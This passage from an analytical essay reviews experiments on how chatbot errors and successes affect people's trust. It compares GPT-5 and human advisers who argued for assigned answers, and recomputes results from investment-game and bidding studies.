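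The result therefore applies mainly to questions on which people's confidence is a poor guide. These include many of the questions people ask chatbots, since they usually ask about things they don't know. Professionals are better able to judge the advice they get. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, clinicians rated wrong recommendations lower even before feedback. Their trust declined over one series of cases but stayed fairly stable over another, which the paper attributes to differences in the cases, in how convincing the advice looked and in where in the series the errors came.

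A claim that one mistake destroys trust in a chatbot can apply only to mistakes that people discover. When mistakes go undiscovered, the danger is that people keep trusting a bad adviser.

Slovic's first explanation for fragile trust was that bad events are more visible than good ones. A chatbot's errors can be less visible than its successes, because a fluent wrong answer looks just like a right one. In other cases errors are still more visible, such as when a user notices a chatbot's code only if it crashes. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and its user discovers half of its errors but confirms only a tenth of its right answers. In every 100 answers, the user will learn of 5 errors and 9 successes, which makes the chatbot look 64% accurate. A user who updated perfectly on that record, without allowing for what they had missed, would trust the chatbot far too little.

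### Chatbots and people with the same record

Experiment 4 compared chatbots with human advisers. The researchers recruited US adults online, and 263 of them served as decision makers: 140 talked to GPT-5 and 123 to another participant. Both kinds of adviser had the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. The adviser was right in either all or half of the first four conversations, and everyone received feedback. The fifth question was one the decision maker had answered with high confidence (90% on average), and the adviser was equally likely to be right or wrong about it.

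| Conversations | Persuaded by chatbot | Persuaded by person |
|---|---|---|
| All five, both records | 83% | 65% |
| First, mixed-record group only | 74% | 50% |
| Fifth, after four right answers | 90% | 51% |
| Fifth, after two right and two wrong | 55% | 45% |

The first row includes conversations in which the adviser supported an answer the participant already held, so its rates are higher than they would be for persuasion alone. In the other rows, the adviser disagreed with the participant's answer.

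Chatbots with a perfect record had a 35-point advantage over chatbots with a mixed one. For human advisers, the advantage was 6 points, which could easily be due to chance. The difference between these two advantages was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002).

The preregistered test of whether a good record raises persuasion found no reliable increase. It compared the fifth conversation with all first conversations, where the chatbot's persuasion rate was already 83%. But the adviser was right in 80% of those first conversations and only half of the fifth ones, and people are easier to persuade of true answers. The mixed-record group's first conversations are a fairer baseline, because its advisers were right less often in them. In that exploratory comparison, a perfect record raised the chatbot's persuasion rate from 74% to 90% (p = 0.04). With a different baseline, the evidence was weaker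 (p = 0.10).

The mixed record also suggests that errors had a larger effect than successes. With two successes and two errors, the chatbot's rate fell by 19 points, from 74% to 55%. It would not have changed if successes and errors had equal effects. Four successes added 16 points, or 4 each. If the two successes in the mixed group also added 4 points each, the two errors must have removed 27 points, or 13.5 each, which is about 3.4 times the effect of a success.

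This is better evidence of an asymmetry than the comparison of Experiments 1 and 2, because it comes from a single experiment and a lower starting rate. It is still rough, because the first-conversation rate covers only about half the group and adding up percentage points ignores the limit on how high the rate can go. It also doesn't imply a bias, since a ratio of 3.4 would be correct for someone who expected the chatbot to be right about 77% of the time.

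### What this means for forgiving machines

The claim that people forgive machines less could mean that a machine loses more from its errors than a person does. The experiment gives this some support, since the chatbot lost 19 points with a mixed record and the human adviser lost only 5. But at most 56 people disagreed with a human adviser in the first conversation, so the 14-point gap is very uncertain.

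The results show no sign that people rely less on a machine than on a person after the same errors, which is another possible reading of the claim. After a mixed record, the chatbot persuaded 55% of people and the human 45%, and participants rated the two about equally reliable (4.0 and 3.8 out of 7). The chatbot differed from the human mainly in getting more credit for being right. After a perfect record, participants rated the chatbot 5.4 and the human 4.3, although they thought both had seldom been wrong.

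Jones and colleagues suggest that people may see a chatbot as more consistent than a person, so its past performance better predicts how it will perform in future. Someone who believed this should learn more from a chatbot's successes and errors than from a person's. The perfect automation schema also includes the belief that machines behave the same way every time, but people can see a chatbot as consistent without expecting it to be perfect.

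Another explanation is that the human advisers argued badly, and an adviser who turns out to be right for absurd reasons doesn't deserve much credit. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the chatbot's. Even when arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the chatbot. One told a participant that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Human advisers also gave up their assigned position in 6% of conversations, which GPT-5 never did.

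Human advisers had particular trouble arguing for answers they didn't believe. In the fifth conversation, they persuaded 65% of people when their assigned answer was true and 33% when it was false. When they had to argue against their own original answer, they persuaded 74% and 26%. The chatbot persuaded 78% of people when its answer was true and 63% when it was false, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

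Participants also didn't know for certain what they were talking to. Of those with a chatbot, 94% correctly judged it to be an AI, but 53% of those with a human adviser also thought they were talking to an AI. Among participants with a human adviser, this belief made little difference to how often they changed their answer. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of adviser that also differ in skill, whereas vignettes change only the label on an identical mistake. Researchers could connect the two by giving participants the same chatbot conversations and telling half of them that a person had written the messages.

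### Other experiments with a success comparison

Few other recent experiments on chatbots or similar tools allow a comparison of errors with successes. In *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, published in January 2026, people played seven rounds of an investment game with a chatbot. Their behavioural trust rose from 70.9 to 75.9 after an early success and fell from 76.3 to 71.0 after a later failure, so the fall was only 1.1 times the rise.

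That ratio depends on which rise is compared with the drop. Trust increased by only 0.4 points between the second and fourth rounds. Over all three steps before the fall, it rose by an average of 1.8 points a round, about a third of the later drop. Investments can also change for reasons unrelated to trust. They rose by another 5.5 points in the last round, probably because people decided to bet everything at the end.

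An older result on language models suggests a modest asymmetry. Vafa and colleagues trained a model on their examples of how people generalise from one answer to another. The model predicted that people would change their expectations about a second question 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one, a ratio of 1.4. These figures don't measure the size of the changes.

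The diagram-tool study, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, can't separate the effect of errors from the effect of successes, because everyone saw ten outputs and each extra error replaced a success. Participants bid for the chance to win 50 cents if the tool succeeded, and they paid a randomly drawn price only if their bid was at least that high. Their bids can therefore be compared with a benchmark, because someone who wants to maximise their average earnings should bid exactly what they expect to win.

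| Errors in ten outputs | Bid if future success matches the record | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45¢ | 27¢ |
| 3 | 35¢ | 24¢ |
| 5 | 25¢ | 21¢ |

The average bid was nearly right after a poor record and much too low after a good one. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have expected it to do worse for them than in the demonstration. If that doubt reduced the tool's value to them by 40% at every level of performance, bids should have fallen from 27 cents after a good record to 15 after a poor one. They fell only to 21, about half as far, much like the stated beliefs in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*.
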